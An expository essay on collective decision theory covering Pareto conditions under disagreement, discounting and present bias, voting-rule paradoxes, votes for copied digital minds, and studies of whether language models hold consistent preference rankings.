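Suppose the group sides with Ann, and there is also a concert ticket that only Bob cares about. By strong Pareto, the group prefers that he have the ticket. Since it expects rain, it would rather promise him the ticket if Friday is wet than if Friday is dry. But Bob prefers the dry-Friday promise and Ann is indifferent, so strong Pareto requires the group to prefer that promise too. If the group sides with Bob instead, a ticket that only Ann wants leads to the same contradiction. So no group belief and utility function can satisfy strong Pareto here. The group can still satisfy weak Pareto by copying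 Ann and giving Bob's wishes no weight. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) likewise summarises the general theorem as showing that weak Pareto leads to a form of dictatorship and that strong Pareto can't be satisfied.

A group can avoid this result if the value it puts on an outcome can depend on the weather. We could describe Ann and Bob's bet as the choice of a group that thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, but that group would have to value Ann's having the car nine times as much after rain as after dry weather. This is odd, since Ann enjoys the car equally in any weather.

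### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin thinks ex ante Pareto is the condition to give up. He calls a unanimous preference spurious if the members hold it for conflicting reasons, and illustrates this with a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want to modernise and expect the bridge to bring in many new goods and ideas. The rest want to keep their way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without changing much. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if the people agree. They all want it, but Mongin argues that their agreement gives the organisation no reason to build it.

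In his view, an outside observer needs reasons to prefer one option, and people's preferences are not reasons in themselves. The observer must therefore look at the reasons behind the preferences, and in this case those reasons conflict. The observer isn't obliged to support or oppose the bridge, and needs some other basis for deciding.

One could answer that people are entitled to get what they all want, whatever their reasons. Mongin largely accepts this for decisions that citizens make for themselves, but he bases it on democratic sovereignty, which he distinguishes from the Pareto principle. That view could allow Ann and Bob's agreement. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, describe two people who bet 100 dollars on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. They agree to the bet only because they disagree about the answer, but that is no reason for whoever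 holds the money to refuse to pay the winner. Mongin's argument is much stronger against an organisation that cites a spurious agreement as proof that a project is good for people than against a machine that carries out a contract its owners chose.

### Averaging beliefs

In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a compromise, a Pareto condition that applies only to options whose results depend on events to which all the members assign the same probability. It covers a coin toss for the car but not a bet on the weather. They proved that if a group with a single belief and utility function satisfies this condition, its utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. If Ann and Bob have equal weights, the group gives rain a probability of 0.5 and is indifferent between the bet and the coin toss, even though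 both of them prefer the bet.

Dietrich adds a piece of news to the original example, a duel. Two gentlemen want to fight, and each gives himself a 0.85 chance of winning. The first values winning at 1 and losing at −5. The second values winning at 1 and losing at 0. Both value not fighting at 0. If we average their utilities and probabilities, a win for the first man is worth 0.5 to the group, a win for the second is worth −2, and each is equally likely to win. The duel is therefore worth −0.75, so the group prefers not to fight.

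The second man may have a superior weapon, which would guarantee his victory. The first man thinks the probability that the second man has one is 0.1, while the second man thinks it is 0.7. Both then learn that the second man doesn't have one. After this, the first man puts his own chance of winning at 0.94, and the second puts the first man's chance at 0.5. The group can either average the men's original beliefs and update the result, or average their beliefs after each man has updated his own.

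| Method | Probability that the first man wins | Value of the duel to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic average, then update | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Update, then arithmetic average | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Geometric average, in either order | 0.80 | 0.01 |

With arithmetic averages, whether the group wants the duel depends on whether we average the members' probabilities before or after updating on the news. With geometric averages, the order makes no difference. For two equally weighted members, a geometric average takes the square root of the product of their probabilities for each possible state of the world, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The ratio between any two states' probabilities in the average therefore depends only on the members' own ratios for those states, and news that rules out other states does not change those ratios.

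Dietrich proves that, with three or more possible states, a group can follow expected utility and Bayes' rule only if it adds up its members' utilities and combines their beliefs geometrically. The theorem also assumes that the group responds continuously to its members' preferences and that it satisfies Pareto indifference whenever the members agree on every probability.

Arithmetic averaging would also fit Bayes' rule if the weights could shift. The first man gave the news a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.3, a ratio of 3 to 1. If the group weighs their new beliefs in that ratio, it reaches the same 0.83 as if it had averaged first. This is the shift in Critch's theorem, applied only to beliefs. The group has to remember what each man predicted in order to shift the weights. Dietrich notes that weights that depend only on the members' current preferences can't solve the problem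 unless one member's beliefs get all the weight.

The geometric rule also violates constancy over time. Under this rule, the duel is worth −0.74 to the group before the news and 0.01 afterwards. The group now prefers to have the duel, although both men wanted to fight all along. So even a group that updates by Bayes' rule can reverse its ranking of two options when no member has changed his ranking of them. The group's ranking of the final outcomes stays the same because the weights on the men's utilities are fixed.

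### What an average can miss

Agreement about probabilities can also be misleading. In an example of Mongin's, two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it in private and put it back. Ten per cent of the balls are white and the rest are black. An observer asks each person how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them (none or two). Someone who drew a white ball will answer 0.1, the probability that the other person also drew a white one. If both answer 0.1, the observer can work out that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even.

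An arithmetic average of their beliefs gives 0.1, and so does a geometric average of their two answers. But if we take the geometric average over the four possible pairs of draws, each person rules out the pairs in which their own ball was black. Only the pair with two white balls remains, so the group correctly concludes that the number is even. Geometric averaging can therefore give different results depending on how finely we describe the possibilities. Dietrich counts this in favour of arithmetic averaging, but adds that in practice people's own beliefs also tend to change when we describe the possibilities in more detail.

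In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Pivato and Tchouante conclude that we should separate the problem of weighing people's wishes from the problem of combining their beliefs. The first is an ethical question, while the second is a question about evidence, and the best way to combine beliefs depends on where they came from. Their first Pareto condition relies on events whose probabilities people with very different beliefs will almost agree on. For example, Ann and Bob may expect very different amounts of rain, but both will think that a late decimal digit of the exact amount is about as likely to be odd as even. The condition makes the group's utility a weighted sum of the members' utilities but does not determine the group's beliefs.

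Members may also lack precise probabilities. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) study members who each consider a range of probabilities plausible. Such a member ranks one option at least as high as another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the range. Ordinary Pareto conditions don't cover members who can't decide, so Kurata and Nakamura consider a companion condition under which, if no member ranks one option at least as high as another, the group doesn't either.

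The condition is more demanding than it sounds. Suppose two politicians both think the probability of a trade war is between 0.2 and 0.8. A reform would be worth 30 to the first politician if there is a trade war and −70 if there isn't. To the second, it would be worth −70 if there is a trade war and 30 if there isn't. The status quo is worth 0 to both. The reform is worth 10 to the first politician at a probability of 0.8, and 10 to the second at a probability of 0.2. So neither ranks the status quo at least as high as the reform, and the condition prevents the group from doing so, even though the politicians' average utility from the reform is −20 whether or not there is a trade war.

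This unanimity is spurious even though the members have the same range of beliefs, because each relies on a different part of it. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, if the members' tastes are diverse enough, the group can give weight to several members' tastes only if those members share a single precise probability. Otherwise it must adopt one member's tastes. The problem disappears if the condition applies only where members agree about how good the outcomes are. The group may then add up utilities, but whichever plausible probability we pick from each member, the group's own range must contain some weighted average of those we picked. For example, if one member's range is 0.6 to 0.8 and another's is 0.2 to 0.3, the group can't settle on 0.8 alone, because no weighted average of 0.6 and 0.2 is that high.

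### Which condition should give way?

Ann and Bob's group can't do all three of satisfying ex ante Pareto, keeping to its plan and leaving its ranking of *x* and *y* unchanged, unless it always favours the same person.

The two members achieve the least by giving up the plan. Suppose they agree to the bet on Thursday but reopen the question on Saturday with equal weights and a coin toss. The loser of the bet will want to do this. If both members foresee it, each expects 0.5 from the start, and they lose the benefit of the bet.

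The choice between the other two conditions depends on whose decision it is and why the members disagree. If Ann and Bob are deciding about their own car, know each other's views and still disagree about the weather, constancy over time is the condition to give up. When Bob loses the car, he can truthfully say that nobody has changed their mind about who should have it, but he accepted that risk in return for what he thought was a 0.9 chance of winning. If a third party is judging what would be good for them, or if their forecasts rest on information they haven't shared, the case for ex ante Pareto is much weaker. The third party then has good reason to keep the weights on their wishes fixed.

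A defender of constancy could say that the bet does not violate it, because the group already ranked "*x* after rain" above "*y* after rain" on Thursday and still did on Saturday. This describes the plan accurately, but the group's ranking then violates single-profile neutrality. Ann and Bob rank "*x* after rain" against "*y* after rain" just as they rank "*x* after a dry day" against "*y* after a dry day", yet the group ranks the two pairs in opposite ways. So the group still isn't deciding between *x* and *y* on the basis of its members' wishes alone.

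The plan becomes harder to keep to when the bets continue. If Ann and Bob make the same forecasts every day and treat the days as independent, the ratio of their weights reaches 81 to 1 after two rainy days and more than three billion to one after ten. The new weights apply to everything the machine does afterwards, including decisions that have nothing to do with rain. Critch and Russell note that such a contract succeeds only if the parties are still willing to uphold it after its bets are settled, and that in practice they usually keep some control over whoever acts for them. Owners who foresee this might limit how far the weights can move. They would give up some expected utility at the start, but the loser would have less reason to break the agreement.

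## Members who discount the future at different rates

Ann and Bob's group changed its ranking because they disagreed about the weather. A group whose members agree about all the facts can also change its ranking if some members are more patient than others. Suppose Ann and Bob own a small wood and share whatever it earns. If they cut down the trees in year 10, each gets 1 unit of utility. If they wait until year 11, the trees will have grown, and each gets 1.3 units. They value the money in the same way when it arrives, but Ann multiplies a benefit by a discount factor of 0.9 for every year she has to wait for it, and Bob's discount factor is 0.5.

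The group gives both members equal weight and averages their discounted utilities, which ranks the options in the same order as adding them would.

| | Fell in year 10 | Fell in year 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, asked today | 0.349 | 0.408 |
| Bob, asked today | 0.0010 | 0.0006 |
| **Group, asked today** | **0.175** | **0.204** |
| Ann, asked in year 10 | 1 | 1.17 |
| Bob, asked in year 10 | 1 | 0.65 |
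| **Group, asked in year 10** | **1** | **0.91** |

Today the group prefers to wait until year 11, but when year 10 comes it prefers to fell the trees immediately. Ann wants to wait on both occasions and Bob never does, so the group violates constancy over time.

The relative weight of the members' stakes has changed. Seen from today, a unit of benefit in year 10 is worth about 357 times as much to Ann as to Bob, so her preference decides the outcome. When year 10 arrives, that unit is worth the same to both. By measuring utility from the present each time, the group has in effect multiplied Ann's utilities by 2.9 and Bob's by 1,024. This changes the totals but neither person's ranking, just as multiplying Sam's utilities by four did.

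The further away a choice is, the more patient the group is about it.

| Years until the earlier option | Ann's weight relative to Bob's | Group's discount factor for the extra year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 19 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 357 | 0.90 |

A gain from 1 to 1.3 is worth a year's wait only if the discount factor is above 0.77, so the group changes its mind in year 9. Economists call this pattern present bias. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that a weighted sum of utilities always produces it when the members share a utility function and at least two with positive weight have different discount factors. If the members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group's average weight on year *t* is

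∫₀¹ δᵗ dδ = 1/(1 + *t*).

This is the formula for hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to describe a single person with a present bias. A researcher who estimates a population's average preferences may therefore find a present bias even if every individual is consistent.

### Why other ways of combining utilities don't help

The published theorem, in Jackson and Yariv (2015), also covers ways of combining the members' utilities other than adding them. It applies to methods that give each stream of shared consumption a single value for the group, where this value varies smoothly with consumption. If members differ at all in their time preferences, every such method that is Pareto-efficient and non-dictatorial is time-inconsistent. Jackson and Yariv call a method time-consistent if its ranking of two streams stays the same when we put the same extra year in front of both, and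 does not depend on years in which the streams are identical. Tjalling Koopmans had shown in 1960 that a group with time-consistent preferences must use one discount factor and one utility function for every year.

The next step in the proof is to determine what that discount factor could be. Suppose Ann and Bob's group uses 0.7, halfway between their own factors. A change could add 48 units of utility for each of them this year, take away 140 next year and add 100 the year after.

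| | Discount factor | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 | 48 − 126 + 81 = 3 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 48 − 70 + 25 = 3 |
| Group | 0.7 | 48 − 98 + 49 = −1 |

Both members want the change and the group rejects it, which violates weak Pareto. Bob likes the extra 48 now, and Ann likes the 100 at the end. For someone with discount factor *d*, the change is worth 48 − 140*d* + 100*d*², or 100(*d* − 0.6)(*d* − 0.8), which is negative only when *d* is between 0.6 and 0.8. If the group uses some other discount factor between 0.5 and 0.9, we can find a change whose value is negative only for discount factors close to that one.

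A discount factor outside the members' range is easier to rule out. With a factor of 0.95, the group would prefer 1.08 next year to 1 now, and both members would disagree. The group must therefore use the discount factor of one of its members. A similar argument over a few more years shows that the group must also use that member's yearly utility function or, if several members have the same discount factor, a combination of theirs. If everyone discounts at the same rate, the group can average the members' utilities for each year and remain consistent.

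Unlike Arrow's theorem, this result needs only one set of members' preferences and does not use pairwise independence. The dictator can also be a different person if the members' preferences are different. Jackson and Yariv compare the result with Mongin's theorem about groups whose members disagree about probabilities. In their comparison, years correspond to possible states of the world and discount factors to probabilities.

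Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, reached a related conclusion for groups in which each person can have a separate stream of consumption. If the group satisfies a Pareto condition, keeps to its plans and ignores past consumption, then the members' utilities must be additive over time, and the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. If the group's ranking of two streams must also stay the same when both are postponed, all the members must have the same constant discount rate. Zuber considers these conditions unlikely to hold for real people.

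### Voting on plans

Ann and Bob could use votes instead of utilities, with a third owner, Carol, to break ties. The result of each vote would then change only if someone changed their mind. In the salary example, the member with the middle favourite decided every vote. Carol has the middle discount factor, 0.7, but she would lose the vote on the change that adds 48, takes away 140 and adds 100, because Ann and Bob both want it. The table compares this plan with another and with leaving things as they are.

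| Plan (change this year, next year, the year after) | Ann | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +48, −140, +100 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| +38, −90, +50 | −2.5 | 5.5 | −0.5 |

Ann and Bob prefer the plan that starts with 48 to no change. Bob and Carol prefer the plan that starts with 38 to the one that starts with 48. Ann and Carol prefer no change to the plan that starts with 38, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Jackson and Yariv show that majority voting over consumption streams always has such cycles when three or more members share a utility function and no majority of them has the same discount factor, unless the group limits which streams it will consider.

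### Planners in the laboratory

*Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014) tested whether people who decide on behalf of others show the same present bias. Sixty subjects at a UCLA laboratory acted as social planners, each making 38 choices between two sets of payoffs for a group of three. The computer then paired the subjects at random, and each received what their partner's choice gave to one of the three roles, so planners' choices affected only other people's earnings.

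Jackson and Yariv gave each member of the imaginary group a discount factor, calculated what future payments would be worth to that member, and showed the planners the results, so nobody had to wait for money. In one pair of choices, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third always received 80.

| | Discount factor 0.2 | Discount factor 0.9 | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
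| 105 at once | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 one period later | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 after one period | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 after two periods | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

A planner who maximises the total takes the 105 when it is available immediately, but waits for the 160 when both payments are delayed by another period. More than a third of the subjects did this. Across three such pairs of choices, 75 per cent of the subjects were present-biased and one of the 60 was time-consistent. Just under a third chose as if they cared only about the total, and the others also gave some weight to equality.

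Planners who saw only payoffs had no reason to think about time, so the experiment is mainly evidence about how people weigh gains to one person against losses to another. This is also a strength, because most subjects tended to favor the larger total, and with members like these that was enough to produce a present bias. But no planner had the chance to abandon a plan they had already made.

### Letting the date matter

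In *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (2018), Antony Millner and Geoffrey Heal make this last point as part of a broader reply. They argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines two other properties. In Ann and Bob's case, the three properties require the following.

- **Stationarity:** postponing both options equally doesn't change the group's ranking. Today, it must choose between felling in year 10 and in year 11 as it would between felling now and next year.
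- **Time invariance:** the group answers the same question in the same way whenever it comes up. In year 10, it must choose between felling at once and waiting a year as it would have done today.
- **Time consistency:** the group still prefers its plan when the time comes. If it prefers year 11 today, it must still prefer year 11 in year 10.

Any two of these properties imply the third, as Yoram Halevy observed in a simpler setting. The theorem shows that a group that gives weight to members with different discount factors can't satisfy stationarity. It can therefore satisfy time invariance or time consistency, but not both. Jackson and Yariv took time invariance for granted, and Millner and Heal propose giving it up.

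To do this, the group lets the members' weights depend on the calendar date. If member *i* starts with weight *w*ᵢ and has discount factor βᵢ, the weight after τ years is

*w*ᵢ(τ) = *w*ᵢβᵢ^τ / Σⱼ *w*ⱼβⱼ^τ.

These weights change over time even if nobody learns anything, unlike the weights in Critch's machine. By year 10, Ann has 99.7 per cent of the weight and Bob has 0.3 per cent.

| | Equal weights at every date | Weights that move with the date |
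|---|---|---|
| Today: 1 now or 1.3 next year? | 1 now | 1 now |
| Today: 1 in year 10 or 1.3 in year 11? | 1.3 in year 11 | 1.3 in year 11 |
| In year 10: 1 now or 1.3 next year? | 1 now | 1.3 next year |

With moving weights, the group satisfies constancy over time when it compares felling in year 10 with felling in year 11. But it now reverses its ranking of felling "at once" and felling "a year from now", even though Ann and Bob each rank these the same way at every date. Two couples with the same preferences and identical woods would choose differently if one couple had made its plan ten years earlier. So the group has given up a form of profile dependence to get constancy over time.

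Millner and Heal presented their formula as the only one that keeps a weighted sum of utilities time-consistent. Ma (2023) published a correction with an example showing that the formula is sufficient but not necessary for time consistency, although a further assumption can make it necessary. The main point still holds because it requires only one time-consistent rule that gives weight to more than one member.

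*Collective Intertemporal Choice* (Millner and Heal, 2016), an earlier version of the reply, also criticises the laboratory study. A test of time consistency would have planners choose between two streams, carry out the first period of the one they chose, and then choose again between what remained of the two. The experiment offered only one-off choices, so it gives strong evidence against stationarity but very little evidence about whether planners would keep to their plans.

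Evidence from households fits this reading. In a 2014 study of household spending, Abi Adams and colleagues strongly rejected a model with a single discount factor and fixed weights. They found considerable support for a model in which members have different discount factors and the weights change in the way the formula requires. They took this as a sign that differences in patience make households inconsistent, but Millner and Heal point out that households that fit this model keep to their plans.

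### What the impatient member gives up

Keeping the group's choices consistent eventually leaves Bob with almost no influence. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (Alcalá, 2016) shows that the moving weights also arise without a planner, when members with different discount factors share consumption and savings efficiently. In the long run, the weight of every member except the most patient one shrinks towards zero. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) says informally that everyone but the most patient member "starve[s] to death". Impatient members borrow to consume more early on and have to repay later.

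Even a tiny difference in patience eventually has this effect, though it may take a very long time. If Bob's discount factor were 0.89 instead of 0.5, Ann would have about three times his weight after a century and 87 times after four centuries.

Whether this is unfair to Bob depends on what he gets in return. Suppose the couple disagree about two decisions, one this year and one in year 10. Getting one's way is worth 1 in the first and 3 in the second.

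| | Ann's value today | Bob's value today |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin each time | 1.02 | 0.50 |
| Bob decides this year, Ann in year 10 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

Both prefer the exchange to the coin tosses. But if the group returns to equal weights in year 10, it will toss a coin over the second decision. Ann can foresee this, so she has no reason to give way now. The exchange therefore needs the same commitment as the bet on the weather.

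Millner and Heal defend moving weights with the example of two sisters, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner divides it equally. Ada is impatient and spends most of her share over the next ten years, while Bertha saves. A time-invariant planner who looks only at the sisters' future would then give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would find this unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed her share. Millner and Heal point out that the moving weights are equivalent to fixed weights on utility over the sisters' whole lives, counted from the date of the inheritance, so Ada's past consumption still counts.

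With the wood, by contrast, Bob has received nothing by year 10, and he has lost his influence over the felling only because, ten years earlier, he cared little about what would happen in year 10. He might accept this if he had gained from the arrangement in some other way, but otherwise it is hard to see why his old impatience should count for more than what he wants now. The starting date raises the same doubt, because it determines how much each person counts. An inheritance provides an obvious date, but a couple who have shared a house for thirty years may have none.

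Millner and Heal think that time invariance may describe some groups better. In their example, a country discovers oil that will last for generations, and in each period the citizens then alive decide how much to extract. Some want to favour the present and others the future. If the balance between these views stays the same, each generation will weigh them in the same way and may overturn the previous generation's plans. Later citizens never agreed to the original plan, so they have less reason than Bob to accept weights based on someone else's patience.

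## When members join, leave or are copied

The citizens in the oil example may overturn an earlier plan simply because they are not the people who made it. None of the four conditions for a stable group ranking covers this case, because each compares the rankings of the same members.

A group's preference can reasonably reverse when its members change. Suppose a committee of three decides by majority vote, and Ruth and Tove prefer A to B while Sam prefers B to A. If Tove retires and her successor, Uma, prefers B, the committee switches from A to B although nobody has changed their mind. It would be strange to hold the committee to Tove's opinion after she has left. A condition that applies to groups with changing membership therefore can't forbid all such reversals, but it can limit which arrivals and departures may cause them.

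### Reinforcement

If two separate groups use the same rule on the same options and both choose *x*, reinforcement requires the merged group to choose *x* too. If there are ties, the merged group must choose exactly the options that came first in both groups. This resembles a Pareto condition with groups in place of members. Newcomers can change a group's choice only if they would have chosen differently by themselves.

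Instant-runoff voting violates reinforcement. In the example below, A wins in both districts of a town but is the first candidate eliminated when the town counts all the ballots together.

| | North | South | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| B, A, C | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Eliminated | B | C | A |
| Final count | A 7, C 6 | A 7, B 6 | B 17, C 9 |

Every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner violates it too. Take a group of six in which two members rank the options ABC, two BCA and two CAB. The majorities form a cycle, and we can suppose the rule chooses A. In a second group, two members rank the options ACB and one ranks them CAB, so A is the Condorcet winner. When the groups merge, C beats both A and B by five votes to four, so the rule must choose C, although it chose A for each group separately. If the rule chooses B or C in the first group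 instead, renaming the options in the second group gives the same conflict.

The Borda count ties all three options in the first group and chooses A in the second. In the merged group A has 11 points, C has 10 and B has 6, so A wins, as reinforcement requires. The Borda count is a scoring rule, meaning it gives an option a fixed number of points for each place in a member's ranking. Counting first places is another scoring rule. All scoring rules satisfy reinforcement, because an option with the highest total in each of two groups also has the highest total in the merged group.

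In 1975 H. Peyton Young proved the converse, that any rule satisfying reinforcement, anonymity, neutrality and a continuity condition is a scoring rule. Continuity means that if a group has a single winner, enough identical copies of that group can outvote any other fixed group. To see where the points come from, we can describe a profile by how many members hold each ranking. With three options this gives six numbers, so each profile has a position in six-dimensional space. Merging two groups adds their numbers, so reinforcement implies that the profiles where A wins form a region with no dents, as do the profiles where B wins. A flat boundary can separate two such regions, and its equation multiplies each of the six numbers by a constant and adds the results. Each constant is the difference between the points A and B receive from that ranking.

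John Smith had proved a similar theorem for group rankings in 1973. In his version, if two groups both rank *x* at least as high as *y*, so does the merged group, and it ranks *x* strictly higher if either group does. This condition implies strong Pareto if a one-member group always adopts that member's ranking, because we can build any larger group by adding one person at a time.

Smith's theorem also implies a conflict between Smith's condition, which governs mergers, and pairwise independence, which governs changes of mind. When there are three or more options, a group that treats its members and options equally can satisfy both conditions only if it is always indifferent between all the options. Any scoring rule that doesn't always tie every option violates pairwise independence, because by Wilson's theorem it would otherwise have a dictator or an inverse dictator, and anonymity excludes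 both.

### The no-show paradox

Unlike reinforcement, participation applies even when newcomers would have chosen a different option from the existing group. It requires that nobody who joins a vote gets a result they like less than the one the others would have reached without them. Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams, who introduced the condition, found that the single transferable vote (instant-runoff voting when there is one winner) violates it, and called this the no-show paradox.

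| | Without the newcomers | With them |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 5 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 6 |
| First places | A 3, B 4, C 6 | A 5, B 4, C 6 |
| Eliminated | A | B |
| Final count | B 7, C 6 | C 10, A 5 |

The two newcomers rank C last. If they had stayed at home, B would have won, which they would have preferred. None of the original 13 voters changed a ranking, unlike in the earlier example, where an option lost because existing voters raised it. The result is also hard to defend by appealing to the majority, because even with the newcomers, B beats C by nine votes to six and A by ten to five.

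Scoring rules satisfy participation if a higher place never earns fewer points than a lower one and ties are broken in a fixed way. A newcomer gives the current winner at least as many points as any option they like less, so no such option can overtake it.

A rule that always elected the Condorcet winner would have chosen B both times in this example, but Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that no such rule satisfies participation when there are at least four options and 25 voters. With three options, one such rule that does satisfy participation is maximin with ties broken alphabetically. Maximin chooses the option whose worst result against any other option is least bad.

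In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) reduced the number of voters from 25 to 12 and showed that 12 is the minimum for four options. Their proof starts with ten voters, of whom two rank the options ABDC, two DCAB, three BDCA and three CABD. Exchanging A with D and B with C leaves this profile unchanged, so we can assume that A or B wins, because the argument for C or D is the same after the exchange.

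| Step | Who joins or leaves | Winner under participation | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two ABCD voters join | A or B | None |
| 2, if A won step 1 | Two BDCA voters leave and one ACDB voter joins | A | C |
| 2, if B won step 1 | One DCAB voter and two CABD voters leave | B or D | None |
| 3, if B won step 2 | Two BADC voters join | B | A |
| 3, if D won step 2 | One ABCD voter leaves and three DCBA voters join | D | B |

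Voters who rank the current winner first can't change the result by joining, because any change would be worse for them. Voters who rank it last can't change the result by leaving, because any change would be better for them, so they would have done better never to join. The two CABD voters rank B third, so when they leave, the winner can only stay B or change to D. Every path ends with a winner other than the Condorcet winner, and the group never has more than 12 voters.

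Brandt and his co-authors found the argument with a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. For up to 11 voters, the solver produced a rule that satisfies both conditions, as a table with 1,204,215 entries. Brandt and his co-authors conclude that a committee of this size need not worry about strategic abstention, but that holds only if it adopts a suitable rule. The familiar rules fail with fewer voters. Every version of maximin violates participation with seven voters. Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that agrees most with the members' preferences between pairs, violates it with four in every version.

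Allowing ties slightly raises the number of voters at which the conflict begins. It begins at 17 voters if members judge a tied result by its best option, and at 14 if they judge it by its worst.

### How many votes should a copy have?

If a voting rule satisfies participation, adding a ballot identical to yours never gives you a worse result. This is harmless when each ballot belongs to a separate person, but it also means that a member who can be copied never gets a worse result by being copied. Suppose Ruth and Tove prefer A to B, and the third member of their committee, an AI system, prefers B to A. If someone makes two copies of the system and each copy also gets a vote, B wins by three votes to two.

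*Ideas wanted*, an early forum post, asked what would become of "one person, one vote" if human minds ran as software and could be copied repeatedly. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raise the problem for digital minds in general, which could outnumber humans well within a human lifetime because software can be copied exactly and quickly. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), they conclude "very tentatively" that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of those minds. They also say it is not obvious whether present AI systems are conscious to any degree.

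They suggest limiting the political power of copies made through illegal mass replication, but they also hold that two minds with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, however each came into existence. They reconcile the two by arguing that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment, and that the limit would remove an incentive to make illegal copies. A copy could still object that it loses influence because of something its maker did.

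They also suggest that related instances of an AI system might share rights and responsibilities, much as a person today is responsible for what they did years ago. If the instances shared a single vote, making copies would add no votes. But copies can come to disagree as they learn different things, and a thousand copies split 501 to 499 would still cast only one vote. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one.

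A voting rule could also make copying useless without identifying the copies. In 2008 the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer studied rules that satisfy participation, treat all options alike and never reward anyone for casting extra votes. With two options, the most responsive of these rules chooses an option if every vote is for it and otherwise tosses a coin. A thousand copies of a voter then have no more effect than one, but 999 separate people who agree also have only an even chance of getting their way against a single opponent. A group that wants the number of supporters to affect the result therefore has to decide who is a separate member.

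Methods that put everyone's utilities on an equal scale don't settle this either, because they fix each member's weight but not the number of members. Shulman and Bostrom also object that these methods could give a digital thermostat the same weight as a psychologically complex mind.

The literature here is thin. The proposals for copies are a few sentences long and don't amount to voting rules, and even less has been written on how to weight successive versions of one model. An online reply, *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, calls some of the propositions too conservative and too anthropomorphic, and compares them to an update of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For voting, at least, the criticism seems fair, because a rule of one vote per person assumes that we can count the persons.

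### Whether language models have rankings

An AI system can be a member in the sense used so far only if it has a ranking. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for one in 23 language models. They drew pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and required each model to pick one. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and fitted the answers to a formula in which the value of each outcome *x* varies around an average μ(*x*) with its own spread σ(*x*):

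P(*x* chosen over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than one per cent of sampled trios of outcomes formed a cycle. Two of the models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, also gave similar rankings in seven languages, under different wordings and in the middle of long software engineering tasks. Nothing in the design of a language model guarantees this. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats properties such as transitivity as restrictions to test.

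In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) applied a stricter test to seven open-weight models. If a model chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either choice. This follows if the model has a single ranking and the same kind of random noise affects every option. Nearly all the models failed on nearly all the tasks, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed the same. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, for example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

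The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Suppose a model chooses A over B 99 per cent of the time, B over C 51 per cent and A over C 54 per cent. These choices fail the stricter test but form no cycle. The formula in *Utility Engineering* can produce these figures if the model's valuation of C varies far more than its valuations of A and B. But this uneven variation would not explain a true cycle like the one with the athlete.

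Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model behaves like a "parliament of thoughts", in which each answer comes from one of several consistent rankings. Such mixtures often predicted unseen choices better than a single ranking did. If this is right, an AI member is itself a group, and its usual choice between two options could reverse simply because one ranking came up more often, without any ranking changing. The evidence is indirect. Several models also needed more than one ranking to compare the populations of American cities, probably because of confusion about the facts and not a conflict of values. The researchers acknowledge that they have no independent check on the rankings they infer and that correlated errors could look similar.

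Even a consistent ranking may not show what a model is disposed to pursue. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that a fitted ranking predicted about 94 per cent of held-out choices in seven recent models. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work was judged best. Work for an outcome that the model ranked high beat work for one it ranked low in 51.2 per cent of blind comparisons, no better than chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better piece 76.8 per cent of the time, so the judges could detect a difference in quality when there was one.

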